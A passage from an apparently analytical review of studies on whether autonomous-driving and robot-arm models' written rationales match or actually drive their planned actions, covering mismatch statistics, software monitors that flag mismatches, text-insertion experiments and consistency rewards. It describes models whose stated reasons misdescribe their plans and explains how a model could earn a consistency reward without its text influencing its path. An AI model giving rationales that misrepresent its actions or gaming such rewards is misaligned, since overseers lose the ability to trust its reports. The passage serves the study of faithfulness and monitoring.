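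The seven tokens reduce to four decisions: stop, slow, keep speed and accelerate. A fixed rule assigns one of these decisions to the path. A path counts as a stop if its final speed is below 0.5 m/s. Otherwise, a speed change of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything less counts as keeping speed.

The token and the path disagree on 83.5% of frames under this rule. The disagreement falls to 19.8% when Zhang and colleagues check only whether the car yields, grouping "stop" with "slow" and "keep" with "accelerate".

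Most of the difference comes from 15,360 frames where the token is for maintaining a speed but the path accelerates. Zhang and colleagues count "maintain slow speed", "maintain moderate speed" and "maintain fast speed" as keeping the current speed. But these tokens refer to a level of speed, and a car moving at 2 m/s has to accelerate to reach a moderate one. Under the *VLADriveBench* rules, acceleration matches "maintain speed" at any speed, and below 5 m/s it is the only match. If all 15,360 frames counted as matches and nothing else changed, the mismatch rate would be about 20%.

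A mismatch rate of 20% isn't necessarily good, however. If a model rarely states that it will yield and rarely yields, its text and plan will usually match by luck. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the rate expected from two unrelated outputs that make each decision equally often:

normalized gap = measured gap / (1 − Σ *p*_text(*k*) · *p*_path(*k*))

Here *p*(*k*) is the share of frames with decision *k*. Suppose the stated maneuver is to yield on 5% of frames and the planned path yields on 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 77% of frames and disagree on 23%. The normalized gap is 1 if the measured gap is also 23%, and 0 if the two always agree.

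| Model | Speed decision differs | Normalized | Yield decision differs | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5% | 0.95 | 19.8% | 0.84 |
| ORION | – | – | 23.8% | 0.97 |
| SimLingo | 49.3% | 0.69 | 43.4% | 0.78 |

SimLingo, which writes a short commentary on its driving, has the highest raw mismatch rate for yielding but the lowest normalized rate. ORION's yield decisions match its plans on 76.2% of frames, which is close to the rate expected if the two were unrelated.

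ORION's result seems to conflict with its strong agreement in *VLADriveBench*. Because ORION outputs no speed token, Zhang and colleagues read its decision differently. They ask it to describe its driving, start the answer with "You should", and check whether ORION is more likely to continue with "decelerate" than with "keep", "maintain" and "accelerate" combined. This forced choice may not match the decision ORION writes when it gives its usual three answers.

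When MindDrive's plan and text conflicted, the plan was usually better. On separate recorded frames, which include an expert's driving for comparison, the language decision was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the path was wrong in 13%. The training data may be part of the cause, since its speed label matches the expert's next three seconds of driving on only 40.0% of frames.

The plan can still be unsafe. On one route with a pedestrian crossing, MindDrive's stated decision in five consecutive frames was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its planned speeds rose, and the car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames. The stated decision was hardly safe here either, since it also didn't call for yielding.

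Zhang and colleagues measured these gaps to motivate their own model, which they trained to keep the two outputs consistent. That gave them a reason to prefer a strict rule, but they also published the yield rates and normalized values that give context for the 83.5%.

### Matching keywords

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 from 100 PhysicalAI-AV scenes and reported a mean consistency of 48.3% between the reasoning and the action. This is almost the same as Alpamayo-R1's 48.8% in the KAIST test, but the two numbers measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

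According to *Drive the Thoughts*, the May 2026 paper uses keyword extraction and simple tests on the car's motion. A keyword list may miss "ease off" as an instruction to slow down, or mistake "no need to stop" for an instruction to stop. A test on motion alone can't distinguish changing lanes from following a bend in the road.

*Drive the Thoughts* gives some idea of how large such errors can be. It includes its own phrase-matching method, which labels the text using about 200 phrases and the path using thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. Among 100 outputs that people had checked, this method found only 9 of the 26 real mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. Mayumu and colleagues used a different procedure, so these results don't establish their error rate. Still, the 48.3% needs to be compared with human labels before it can be used to estimate how often Alpamayo-R1's plan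 contradicts its stated maneuver.

### Measuring the path against the lane

The lane-based check in *Drive the Thoughts* avoids much of the trouble with curved roads. The check uses 150 pairs of rationales and paths from Alpamayo-1.5's drives in AlpaSim.

Before comparing text and path, annotators checked whether each rationale was usable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe maneuver and gave a reason that supported the maneuver. A third of the rationales failed, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Only 16 of 42 rationales about lane changes passed, compared with 61 of 75 about lane keeping.

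For the remaining 100, the annotators decided whether the path carried out the stated maneuver. They had the video and a view of the path from above, so they could account for the shape of the road. They judged 26 paths inconsistent. This 26% rate is lower than the 54% implied by the KAIST test, but the sets aren't comparable, because this one includes speed decisions and excludes most statements about lane changes.

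The paper then tests whether software can find these mismatches. Its best monitor works in five steps:

1. Retrieve the local lanes from a detailed map and list the routes that the car could follow from its position.
2. Choose the route closest to the planned path, by adding up the squared sideways distances between them.
3. Compute how far each point of the path lies to the left or right of that route's center, and how this offset changes.
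4. Give these offsets, the car's speeds and accelerations, and the rationale to a judge, usually a large language model.
5. Have the judge score the match from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm for a score of 1 or 2.

For the trash-bin path, the judge receives offsets that change from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, so it no longer has to estimate how much of the sideways movement came from the road. The next table compares this monitor with simpler ones. F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of mismatches that the monitor finds, so a perfect score is 1.

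| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | none | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Path without lane data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Path with lane data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Path with lane data | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Lane data improved the results for all four judges in the study. Speed also matters because Alpamayo-1.5 produces ten plans per second. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, nearly keeps up at about 0.1 seconds per check. But it raises many more false alarms than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which takes 3.75 seconds per check and had an F₁ of 0.78.

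Some errors remain because the judges take words too literally. One rejected "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. Other errors arise because the monitor receives no distances to other vehicles, so a judge has to guess from the car's speed whether it is keeping its distance. Choosing the route that best fits the car's path might also hide some errors, since if the car takes the wrong branch at a fork, its path will fit that branch well. The judge does see the change in heading, which may reveal larger mistakes.

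The human labels are uncertain too. One annotator labeled most of the pairs, and a second checked only ten and agreed on the consistency of all ten. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, two annotators agreed in 14 of 18 cases, so the 26% could easily change by several percentage points with different annotators.

Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones, so a mismatch is some evidence of danger. But most mismatches were harmless, and a monitor that looks for mismatches can't detect an unsafe path that does what the text says.

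### Evidence from public roads

The evidence comes from recorded scenes and simulation, and none of these studies documents a car on a public road acting against its stated reason. *Drive the Thoughts* mentions three well-known accidents involving automated cars as examples of the harm such systems can do, not as cases of mismatched reasoning. It leaves tests on real-world data to future work.

To establish that a plan contradicts the stated maneuver, an investigator would need the rationale and the plan from the same moment. Observing the car from outside wouldn't be enough, because a driving model replaces its plan several times per second and the car's motion results from many plans. On 45.1% of frames in the simulated routes that Zhang and colleagues logged, MindDrive's plan and the car's later motion differed on whether the car yielded. For SimLingo's speed decisions, the text disagreed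 with the current plan on 49.3% of frames but with the car's later motion on 21.0%.

### Agreement without dependence, and the reverse

In *VLADriveBench*, ORION's plans often matched its text, but inserted instructions to stop made it drive faster. *VLADriveBench* attributes this to the text and the plan responding separately to the same images. AutoVLA's text and plan could match in the same way if both respond separately to its driving instruction. Raising such a model's agreement rate to 100% would make the text a better description of the plan without giving the text any influence over the plan.

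A plan can also depend on text that it contradicts. Suppose the images alone would lead a model to speed up by 2 m/s, and the words "slow down" reduce this by 0.5 m/s. The model still plans to speed up by 1.5 m/s, so every test in this section would count this as a contradiction, even though deleting the words would change the plan. Alpamayo-1.5 may sometimes behave this way, since inserted text moves its path in the stated direction but usually by a small amount. A mismatch therefore shows that the text misdescribes the plan, but not whether the planner ignored the text or gave it less weight than the images or the ego history.

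## Why do tests of the same model disagree?

Three groups have inserted new text into Alpamayo-1.5's rationale and reached different conclusions. *VLADriveBench* calls the text strongly causal. Manalu and colleagues found a consistent response to the text's meaning but describe the link between text and path as weak. *CausalDriveBench* reports no response. The disagreement matters beyond this model because the Alpamayo family is the common testbed for work on driving rationales, according to *Drive the Thoughts*.

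The *CausalDriveBench* result comes from one nuScenes scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The experimenters replaced Alpamayo-1.5's rationale with five others: a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They repeated this with the camera input masked, the ego history masked, and both masked. The five planned paths stayed close together in all four conditions.

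| | *VLADriveBench* | Manalu and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Strong effect | Modest effect | No effect |
| Scenes | Two empty simulated roads | Up to 349 recorded events | One recorded junction |
| Images | Computer-generated | From the model's own type of data | Real, but from another dataset |
| Inserted text | Three fixed sentences in the model's style | A rewritten, negated or borrowed sentence for each scene | Five rationales for different maneuvers |
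| Measure | Change in forward distance at 2 s | Average gap between paths over 6.4 s, minus the paraphrase response | Plotted paths, graded from "no effect" to "good effect" |
| Yardstick | The effect's own variation | The response to blanked cameras | The separate curves that full obedience would produce |
| Sample | 7 seeds × 38 steps on one road, 5 × about 35 on the other | Three seeds per event | One scene |

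The familiarity of the images can't explain why the text had a smaller effect in the nuScenes scene than in the KAIST recordings. Nguyen and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to make the text more influential, so the effect should have been larger in the nuScenes scene. Alpamayo-1.5 also performs fairly well on nuScenes, where its average error of 1.31 m over three seconds is the fourth lowest of the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*.

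### Strong and modest effects of similar size

Whether an effect counts as "strong" or "weak" depends partly on what it is compared with. *VLADriveBench* reports Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by its standard deviation. For the sentence about a stopped car, *d* is −1.04, which is conventionally called large. A shift of any length could give this value if its standard deviation were about the same size. Manalu and colleagues instead divide the effect they measure by the effect of blanking every camera, a far greater disturbance, and get 19% at most.

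In physical units, the two results are much closer. The stopped-car sentence shortened the planned path by 0.391 m after two seconds, equivalent to about 0.2 m/s² of extra braking. If that braking continued for 6.4 seconds, the original and shortened paths would be 4.0 m apart at the end and 1.3 m apart on average. The largest KAIST effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was about half as large, at 2.1 m at the end and 0.64 m on average.

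The KAIST and Uber figures differ by a factor of two, which is a small disagreement for such different experiments. Subtracting the response to a paraphrase lowers the KAIST figure, and so does pooling edits that call for large and small changes in driving. The simulator's unfamiliar images may raise the Uber figure.

### How an effect could disappear from a plot

An effect of this size would be hard to see in the plots from *CausalDriveBench*. Over three seconds, the horizon that the benchmark uses to score ordinary plans, extra braking of 0.1 to 0.2 m/s² shortens a path by 0.45 to 0.9 m, and at 8 m/s the whole path is 24 m long. On a straight road, the slower path also lies on top of the faster one, so only their ends differ.

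The effect of an instruction to turn should be easier to see in the plots, but only if the model obeys it. A sideways shift of a few tenths of a metre could look like no effect. The plots therefore show that Alpamayo-1.5 didn't obey any of the five rationales, which is consistent with the other studies, none of which found a plan that fully carried out the inserted instruction.

The result with both the cameras and the ego history masked is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Neither input could outweigh the text any longer, yet the five paths still didn't spread out. Alpamayo-1.5 may fall back on a default path when so much input is missing, or the new text may never have reached the planner. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of Alpamayo's action expert reads the cached results of the matching layer in the language model. If an experimenter replaces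 the words without recomputing that cache, the planner still receives the old rationale.

Re-inserting the model's own rationale wouldn't reveal this fault, because the path would also stay the same if the text never reached the planner. The check must also show that a different text changes the path. *VLADriveBench* includes both tests. *CausalDriveBench* describes neither for Alpamayo-1.5, though its main text limits the conclusion to the models and scene it tested.

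Other results in *CausalDriveBench* are hard to reconcile with a planner that ignores text. When the prompt asked for a path under changed circumstances, such as a light turning red, Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in only 34% of 1,000 cases and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%. But this tests the response to a prompt rather than to a rationale. Also, 791 of the questions asked for a path over the previous two seconds, so the unusual task may have caused many of the changes.

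### An experiment that would decide

The easiest way to settle the conflict would be for one team to insert Uber's stopped-car sentence into the *CausalDriveBench* scene and the red-light rationale into Uber's empty street. The team would use the same insertion code for both tests and measure the signed change in distance after two seconds.

If both texts shorten both paths by a few tenths of a metre, the finding of "no effect" probably came from judging plots by eye. If both texts shorten the path on the street but neither does at the junction, the scene or its images matter. If only Uber's sentence shortens the path, wherever it is inserted, the wording matters. Running the same exchange through the original *CausalDriveBench* code would then show whether the insertion had failed.

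A general estimate needs many scenes like those in the model's training data. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026), a study of mismatches between text and action, drew the scenes for all its Alpamayo-1.5 experiments from one fixed list of 200 recordings. If several groups tested their inserted texts on those same recordings and published the signed change for each scene, their results would be directly comparable.

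### When either cause is enough

Even a perfect deletion test can miss a real influence. Suppose the images show a pedestrian and the rationale says to stop. If the images alone would make the car brake, it will still brake when the rationale is deleted, just as it would if the planner never used the rationale.

A toy model shows how text can be unnecessary and still able to change the plan. In it, the images contribute 3 points towards braking, the rationale contributes 1, and the car brakes when the total is at least 2.5.

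| Rationale | Points from images | Points from text | Total | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | 3 | 1 | 4 | Brake |
| Deleted | 3 | 0 | 3 | Brake |
| "The road is clear, keep going" | 3 | −1 | 2 | Keep going |

In the KAIST test, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's rationale moved its path almost no further than paraphrasing it did, while contrary text moved it roughly half a metre further. The model did not need the text in those scenes, but the text could still change its path. The deletion result is consistent with *CausalDriveBench*, which found no visible deviation when it masked only the rationale, so the two studies conflict only over contrary text.

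If one test shows that a model drives as well without the text, a developer might save computing time by leaving it out on ordinary roads. But if another test shows that the text can change how the model drives, a false sentence can do harm even on a road where the true sentence didn't help.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make the related criticism that tests which corrupt a language model's reasoning assume the model needs that reasoning to get the answer. When reasoning improves accuracy only slightly, a model that ignores an inserted mistake may be answering from the question alone.

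Masking a model's other inputs can reveal a hidden influence of its text. *CausalDriveBench* did this with OpenREAD, another driving VLA. The five inserted rationales had no visible effect when OpenREAD had its camera input, some effect when the experimenters masked that input, and a clear effect when they also masked the ego history. The masked runs suggest that the text does influence OpenREAD but that the other inputs outweigh it, so the model appears unaffected by its text when all its inputs are available.

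Deletion is also more informative where the model's own text is wrong, because the text and images then imply different plans. For example, Alpamayo-1.5's text on the suburban route of *VLADriveBench* mentions speed bumps that don't exist. If deleting those sentences let the car proceed normally, the text had been holding it back. The Uber group replaced the sentences instead of deleting them.

### Text that the model wouldn't have written

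Inserted text may affect a model differently from text the model writes, partly because of style. A stiff template may be so unlike the training data that the model's response is weak evidence about normal driving. This is probably a minor problem for Alpamayo-1.5, since all three kinds of contrary text in the KAIST test moved its path by similar amounts. Experimenters could also report the probability the driving model assigns to each inserted sentence, to show how unusual the text is for that model.

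When a test replaces a model's stated reason, it is hard to keep the new text from contradicting the image. On an empty road, for example, any text that says to stop for a car is false. Text and images mostly matched during training, so the network may give the text less weight than usual when they conflict. The test would then underestimate how much true text influences the driving. Testers could reduce this problem by choosing scenes where two maneuvers are both reasonable, such as waiting behind a parked truck or passing it.

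Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, mostly avoided this problem by correcting Alpamayo-1.5's text instead of falsifying it. They trained a separate network to predict, from the images and the words so far, whether a rationale would turn out correct. When a correct rationale looked unlikely, their method favored whichever of the model's ten most likely next tokens made one more probable, so the text stayed close to what Alpamayo-1.5 might have written. The share of rationales that an AI judge marked correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

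The model then drove in closed loop on 888 reconstructed recordings. On the 300 hardest, the method more than doubled the number of statements about braking. The car had exceeded the recorded driver's speed by an average of 2.57 m/s, and this fell to 2.27 m/s. The share of drives with collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. These results support the view that the text influences the driving, but modestly.

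A selection effect could explain some of the improvement. Karnik and colleagues defined the hardest recordings as those where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 m from the human's path. Some of that deviation was probably due to chance, so a second run would tend to do better even with the same text. Across all 888 recordings, the car's greatest distance from the human's path fell by a smaller but statistically significant 5.9%, while the drop in collisions from 16.2% to 15.3% was not significant.

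### Random noise and rare large effects

The random noise that Alpamayo's planner starts from can move a path about as far as the largest KAIST text effect, so Manalu and colleagues and the Uber group held it fixed in each comparison. Even with the noise fixed, a test needs many samples. If an edit makes the model stop in a fifth of the cases where it would otherwise have driven on, a test of one scene with one seed would show no change 80% of the time. With three seeds per scene, about half the scenes (0.8³ ≈ 51%) would still show no change.

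Averages can also make a large effect in a few cases look like a small effect in most cases. Karnik and colleagues give an example of a large effect at a junction where the car was turning left and had a yellow arrow, but Alpamayo-1.5's text cited the green light for traffic going straight. When they replaced that text with a sentence telling the car to stop for the arrow, the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six planned paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

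Those two figures put a lower limit on how far the plan moved. If every original path was at least 8.83 m from the human's and one new path was 2.02 m from it, that new path was at least 8.83 − 2.02 ≈ 6.8 m from every original one. This is more than ten times the largest average effect in the KAIST test, 0.64 m. Karnik and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such effects are, but it does show that the KAIST average can't describe every scene.

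### A robot arm that succeeds with gibberish

Measuring a different outcome can reverse the conclusion, even within a single experiment. Karnik and colleagues also tested DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. It writes a rationale about the scene and its next move, then outputs ten small steps that move and turn the arm and open or close its gripper. They ran the same 100 tasks in simulation with different text in place of the model's rationale.

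| Reasoning supplied | Tasks completed | Gripper command differs from original run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claim about what it is holding, inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object's identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Chosen action inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

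The gripper commands changed on 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited traces, which suggests that the text matters. Task success suggests that it hardly does, because the differences are all within the range of chance, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

The details of the gripper results are evidence against the model responding to the text's meaning. Changing "grasp" to "release" altered the gripper commands about as often as deleting the text did, and less often than gibberish did. None of the edits detectably changed how closely the arm approached its target, and the largest average difference was 1.3 mm.

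Even the gripper figures need a baseline. Once the arm moves differently, its later camera images differ too, which can change its commands regardless of the text. The published comparison has no repeat run with the original text and different random choices, so we don't know how much disagreement would occur without an edit.

The average success rate can stay almost the same even when the outcomes of individual runs change. In a larger trial, Karnik and colleagues corrected DeepThinkVLA's text across 1,509 tasks, and the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 tasks, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures. Some of these reversals may also have been due to chance.

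Tests of DeepThinkVLA also disagree. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, an earlier study that Karnik and colleagues cite, measured task success on a related benchmark and found the model sensitive to the objects named in its text. In Karnik and colleagues' own test, changing the object's identity left success at 87%.

Driving studies also have to choose which outcome to measure. The collision rate can stay the same when a car's path moves by half a metre, while a path measurement can detect a shift too small to matter on the road. Neither measure is wrong, but studies that report that text "has no effect" need to say which outcome they measured.

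### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank, at Heidelberg University, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they edit a model's input and check only whether its outputs still fit together. They say a faithful explanation has to reflect the process inside the model, which the tests never examine. A network could produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal routes and still be consistent.

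Researchers ran several existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, and different tests of the same model gave widely different results. Their own measure compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This comes closer to the model's workings, but they call it a measure of self-consistency, like the existing tests.

The objection applies fully to agreement between the stated and planned maneuver, because two separate processes could produce that agreement. It applies less to text edits on driving models, where the rationale is an input to the planner. If editing only the text changes the path, the text has a causal effect on the path. But the edit can't establish that the planner acted on the text's meaning. ORION's path, for example, depends on its text but doesn't follow what the text means.

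Looking inside the network may not explain the disagreement either. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers step by step. When they changed a digit in one step, the next result changed to match 39.3% of the time on average. At the last step, where the model only has to copy its sum into the answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original otherwise.

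They then made the same kind of change inside the network, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in layers 5 to 19, but mostly gave its original answer when they intervened earlier or later. Whether the same written step looks like part of the calculation or looks irrelevant to it therefore depends on which layer is changed.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the error and the model then reaches the answer another way. If so, the intervention changes the mechanism it was meant to measure. In a separate test where the model could continue writing, it openly corrected the inserted error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labeled cases. A driving model might similarly discount a sentence that contradicts its images but otherwise rely on its own text. No one has shown this for Alpamayo-1.5, but the possibility is another reason not to treat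 an ignored false sentence as proof that true sentences have no influence.

The best reply to the general objection is that a test can disprove a claim even if it can't prove it. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves describe self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If instructions to stop reliably make ORION drive faster, its plan doesn't follow the meaning of those instructions, whatever happens inside the network. Likewise, the rationale "nudge left" doesn't match the plan if the path moves right within its lane.

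A test can refute only the claim it tests. If deleting the model's stated reasons leaves its planned path unchanged, the plan didn't need that text, but the text may still be able to affect the path. Similarly, if removing an object from the scene leaves the plan unchanged, the object may still be able to affect it, because another cause may have been enough to produce the same plan.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the model may behave differently in the next scene. For example, Alpamayo-1.5 followed false text about obstacles on an empty street, but not false text denying that there was a car in its lane.

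## Does training for consistency make the reasoning matter more?

Developers can also train a model for consistency, either by rewarding rationales that match the planned path or by training the planner to obey the stated decision. Rewarding a match reliably raises agreement between the text and the path, but only an intervention after training can show whether the path has also come to depend on the text.

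### NVIDIA's reward for matching text

*Alpamayo-R1* starts by restricting the rationales in its training data. Human annotators and language models pick the driving decision from a closed list of seven types for speed, such as yielding or following a lead vehicle, and eight for direction, such as a lane change. The rationale must state that decision and only the causes that led to it.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates several rationale-path pairs for the same scene, and training makes the higher-reward pairs more likely. Part of the reward is for consistency. A program converts the path into basic motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", reads the intended behavior from the rationale, and compares the two by fixed rules. The consistency reward is 1 if speed and direction both match, and 0 if either conflicts or the program can't find a recognized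 decision in the text.

For another part of the reward, a large reasoning model compares the rationale with a reference and grades it from 0 to 5. The last part covers safety and driving quality. NVIDIA tested these rewards on a version with 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo-1.5.

| Training | Path error (ADE) | Rationale grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
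|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus rationale grade | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus grade and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus grade, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The paper reports that consistency rose 37%, from 0.62 to 0.85. In one example, the rationale is to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate. Before reinforcement learning, the planned path stops and never resumes, and afterwards it stops and then accelerates. Some of the average gain could come from clearer writing, because a rationale that the program couldn't read scored zero even if the path was right.

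The second row of the table is the best evidence on whether the path depends on the text. Rewarding only the rationale's grade made the text much better, but the path became slightly worse and matched the text less often. If the path had followed the text closely, it should have improved too. This suggests that the text had little control over the path in this small model, although the test wasn't controlled because training changed the whole network.

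This training also adjusts a different path from the one the car would follow. During reinforcement learning, the language model outputs the path as discrete tokens so that one reward can adjust both text and path. At inference, the separate action expert produces the path. The reward could therefore strengthen the link between the rationale and the token path without strengthening the link between the rationale and the action expert's path. None of the four measures in the table tests this, because none involves changing the text.

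### How a model can earn the reward without using its text

A matching reward depends only on whether a model's text and path agree. Suppose that in one scene the images lead the model to plan to slow down 80% of the time and to keep its speed 20% of the time. It independently chooses which maneuver to state, with the same odds. The text and path then match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of its outputs.

If training teaches the model always to write "slow down", the match rises to 80%, even though the paths don't change. If the model also learns always to slow down in such scenes, the match reaches 100%. An experimenter who replaced the text with "keep speed" would still see the car slow down, because the model has learned to write text that describes a plan the images already determine. This can happen even when the model writes the text first, since the network can predict its own plan from the same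 images.

The same reward can also make the path depend more on the text. As long as the model sometimes writes "keep speed", training favors paths that follow the text, because a path that keeps its speed after those words earns 1 and a path that slows earns 0. This effect fades once the model writes the same maneuver every time. So dependence may grow or hardly change during such training, and the agreement score can be the same either way.

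In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded only agreement between the model's steering label and its planned path. The model plans paths through road works, where cones and barriers replace the usual lane markings. It writes a causal explanation, then one of five steering labels from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right", then a path. Training on explanations reduced the path error by 9.0% compared with training on paths alone. Reinforcement learning then reduced the error by a further 3.0%, even though it did not reward accurate paths.

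The toy example shows how accuracy could improve without the path starting to follow the better-informed text. Rewarding matches favors the maneuver the model already considers most likely, and that maneuver is usually the right one. The reward that Jiang and colleagues used also leaves out the causes in the explanation. After "steer left," a path to the left earns the reward whether the explanation mentions a row of cones or a parked van.

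### What the two Alpamayo models can show

The comparison between Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 seems to be the strongest evidence that training for consistency makes a model's path depend more on its stated reasoning. In both the KAIST and Uber experiments, editing the reasoning text generally moved the path of Alpamayo-1.5, the newer model, further than that of Alpamayo-R1.

But according to NVIDIA's model descriptions, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a new language-model backbone and was trained on far more rationales, and either could explain the difference. For example, a planner trained on four times as many sentences paired with paths has had more chances to learn what "nudge left" means for steering.

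The comparison can support the weaker claim that some difference between the two models made the text more influential. It doesn't show how much of that increase came from reinforcement learning, or from the consistency reward in particular. The trend doesn't continue in later models, since fixed instructions barely changed Alpamayo 2's collision-free rate in the ReactBench-AD tests.

A fair test would take one imitation-trained network, continue training it with and without the consistency reward, and apply the same text edits to both versions. Foutter and colleagues had a similar pair, an Alpamayo model after reinforcement learning and a baseline from before it, but used them for a different comparison.

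### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if producing it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, so it can be functional without being faithful.

To see whether the two properties improve together, the researchers showed an annotator the image from each of 200 recorded scenes, with the rationales from before and after reinforcement learning. The annotator judged whether the rationales differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. Separately, they recorded which model's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

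Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the newer rationale was better, but the paths often improved even when the rationale stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which seems fair for 200 scenes split into six groups. The evaluation is also correlational. The paths could improve without better text, but the text may still have had some influence on both sets of paths. If the baseline was the older Alpamayo release, the change of backbone also affects this comparison.

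### What Pinocchio rewards

The Stanford group's answer was to reward more than the final match. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision for speed and direction, then outputs a path. A critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, judges five links:

- The scene description fits the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
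- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path does what the justification claims.

The critic learned from 40,000 examples labeled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some were ordinary outputs, and others had a deliberate fault, such as a justification copied from another scene. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 against Gemini's labels.

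During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is

*r* = −ADE + Σ log *P*ᵢ(consistent) + format reward

where *P*ᵢ is the critic's probability that link *i* holds. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. Raising a link's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the reward, as much as bringing the path 2.2 m closer to the human driver's.

The next table compares this reward with others, all applied to the same initial planner. The scores come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

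| What the reward favors | Path error (ADE) | All five links hold | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Output that resembles the reference, graded by a general model | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| A path that is less probable after swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 58.3% |
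| Pinocchio's five links | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The gains of "4%" and "18%" in the paper's abstract are percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% respectively to 61.4%. Pinocchio's advantage over the general grader comes from the links between text and path, but the general grader did better on the two links closest to the image.

Rewarding only path accuracy raised the share of paths that fit the justification from 43.2% to 59.1%, so agreement between path and justification can evidently rise as a by-product of better driving.

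### A proxy for faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues present the score as a stand-in for their strict standard of faithfulness, which requires the path to follow an overwritten decision. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a planner could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text.

The first link, consistency between the image and the scene description, may not even be necessary for faithfulness. A planner that brakes because its own text mentions a hallucinated pedestrian is faithful by that standard, but its scene description doesn't fit the image. The proof assumes that any step the planner generates from the previous one also fits it, and a hallucination breaks this assumption. The first link is therefore better understood as an accuracy check, which is useful in its own right.

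The labeling instructions also differ from the stated aim for the second link. They tell Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. If Gemini complies, the labels don't directly measure whether the justification follows from the description.

The planner was trained against a critic that imitates Gemini, and Gemini also produced the final scores. Some of the gain could therefore come from the planner writing text that suits Gemini's scoring standards. New human ratings of the trained planners would show how much.

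One reward in the comparison, listed in the row with swapped text, does involve an intervention. The researchers replaced the planner's justification and decision with ones that implied a different maneuver, and rewarded the planner when its original path became less probable. This directly encourages some dependence on the text, but not full dependence, because the planner earns the reward even if the swapped text only confuses it. Its overall consistency score was almost the same as with the accuracy reward alone, but that score measures agreement and can't reveal a gain in dependence. Running the swaps on all six planners after training would have shown which reward made the text matter most.

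### Five hazards against three

The 1.6-fold gain comes from a test with edited images. Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the edit, and gave full marks if the text mentioned the hazard and the planned path changed sensibly in response.

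| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
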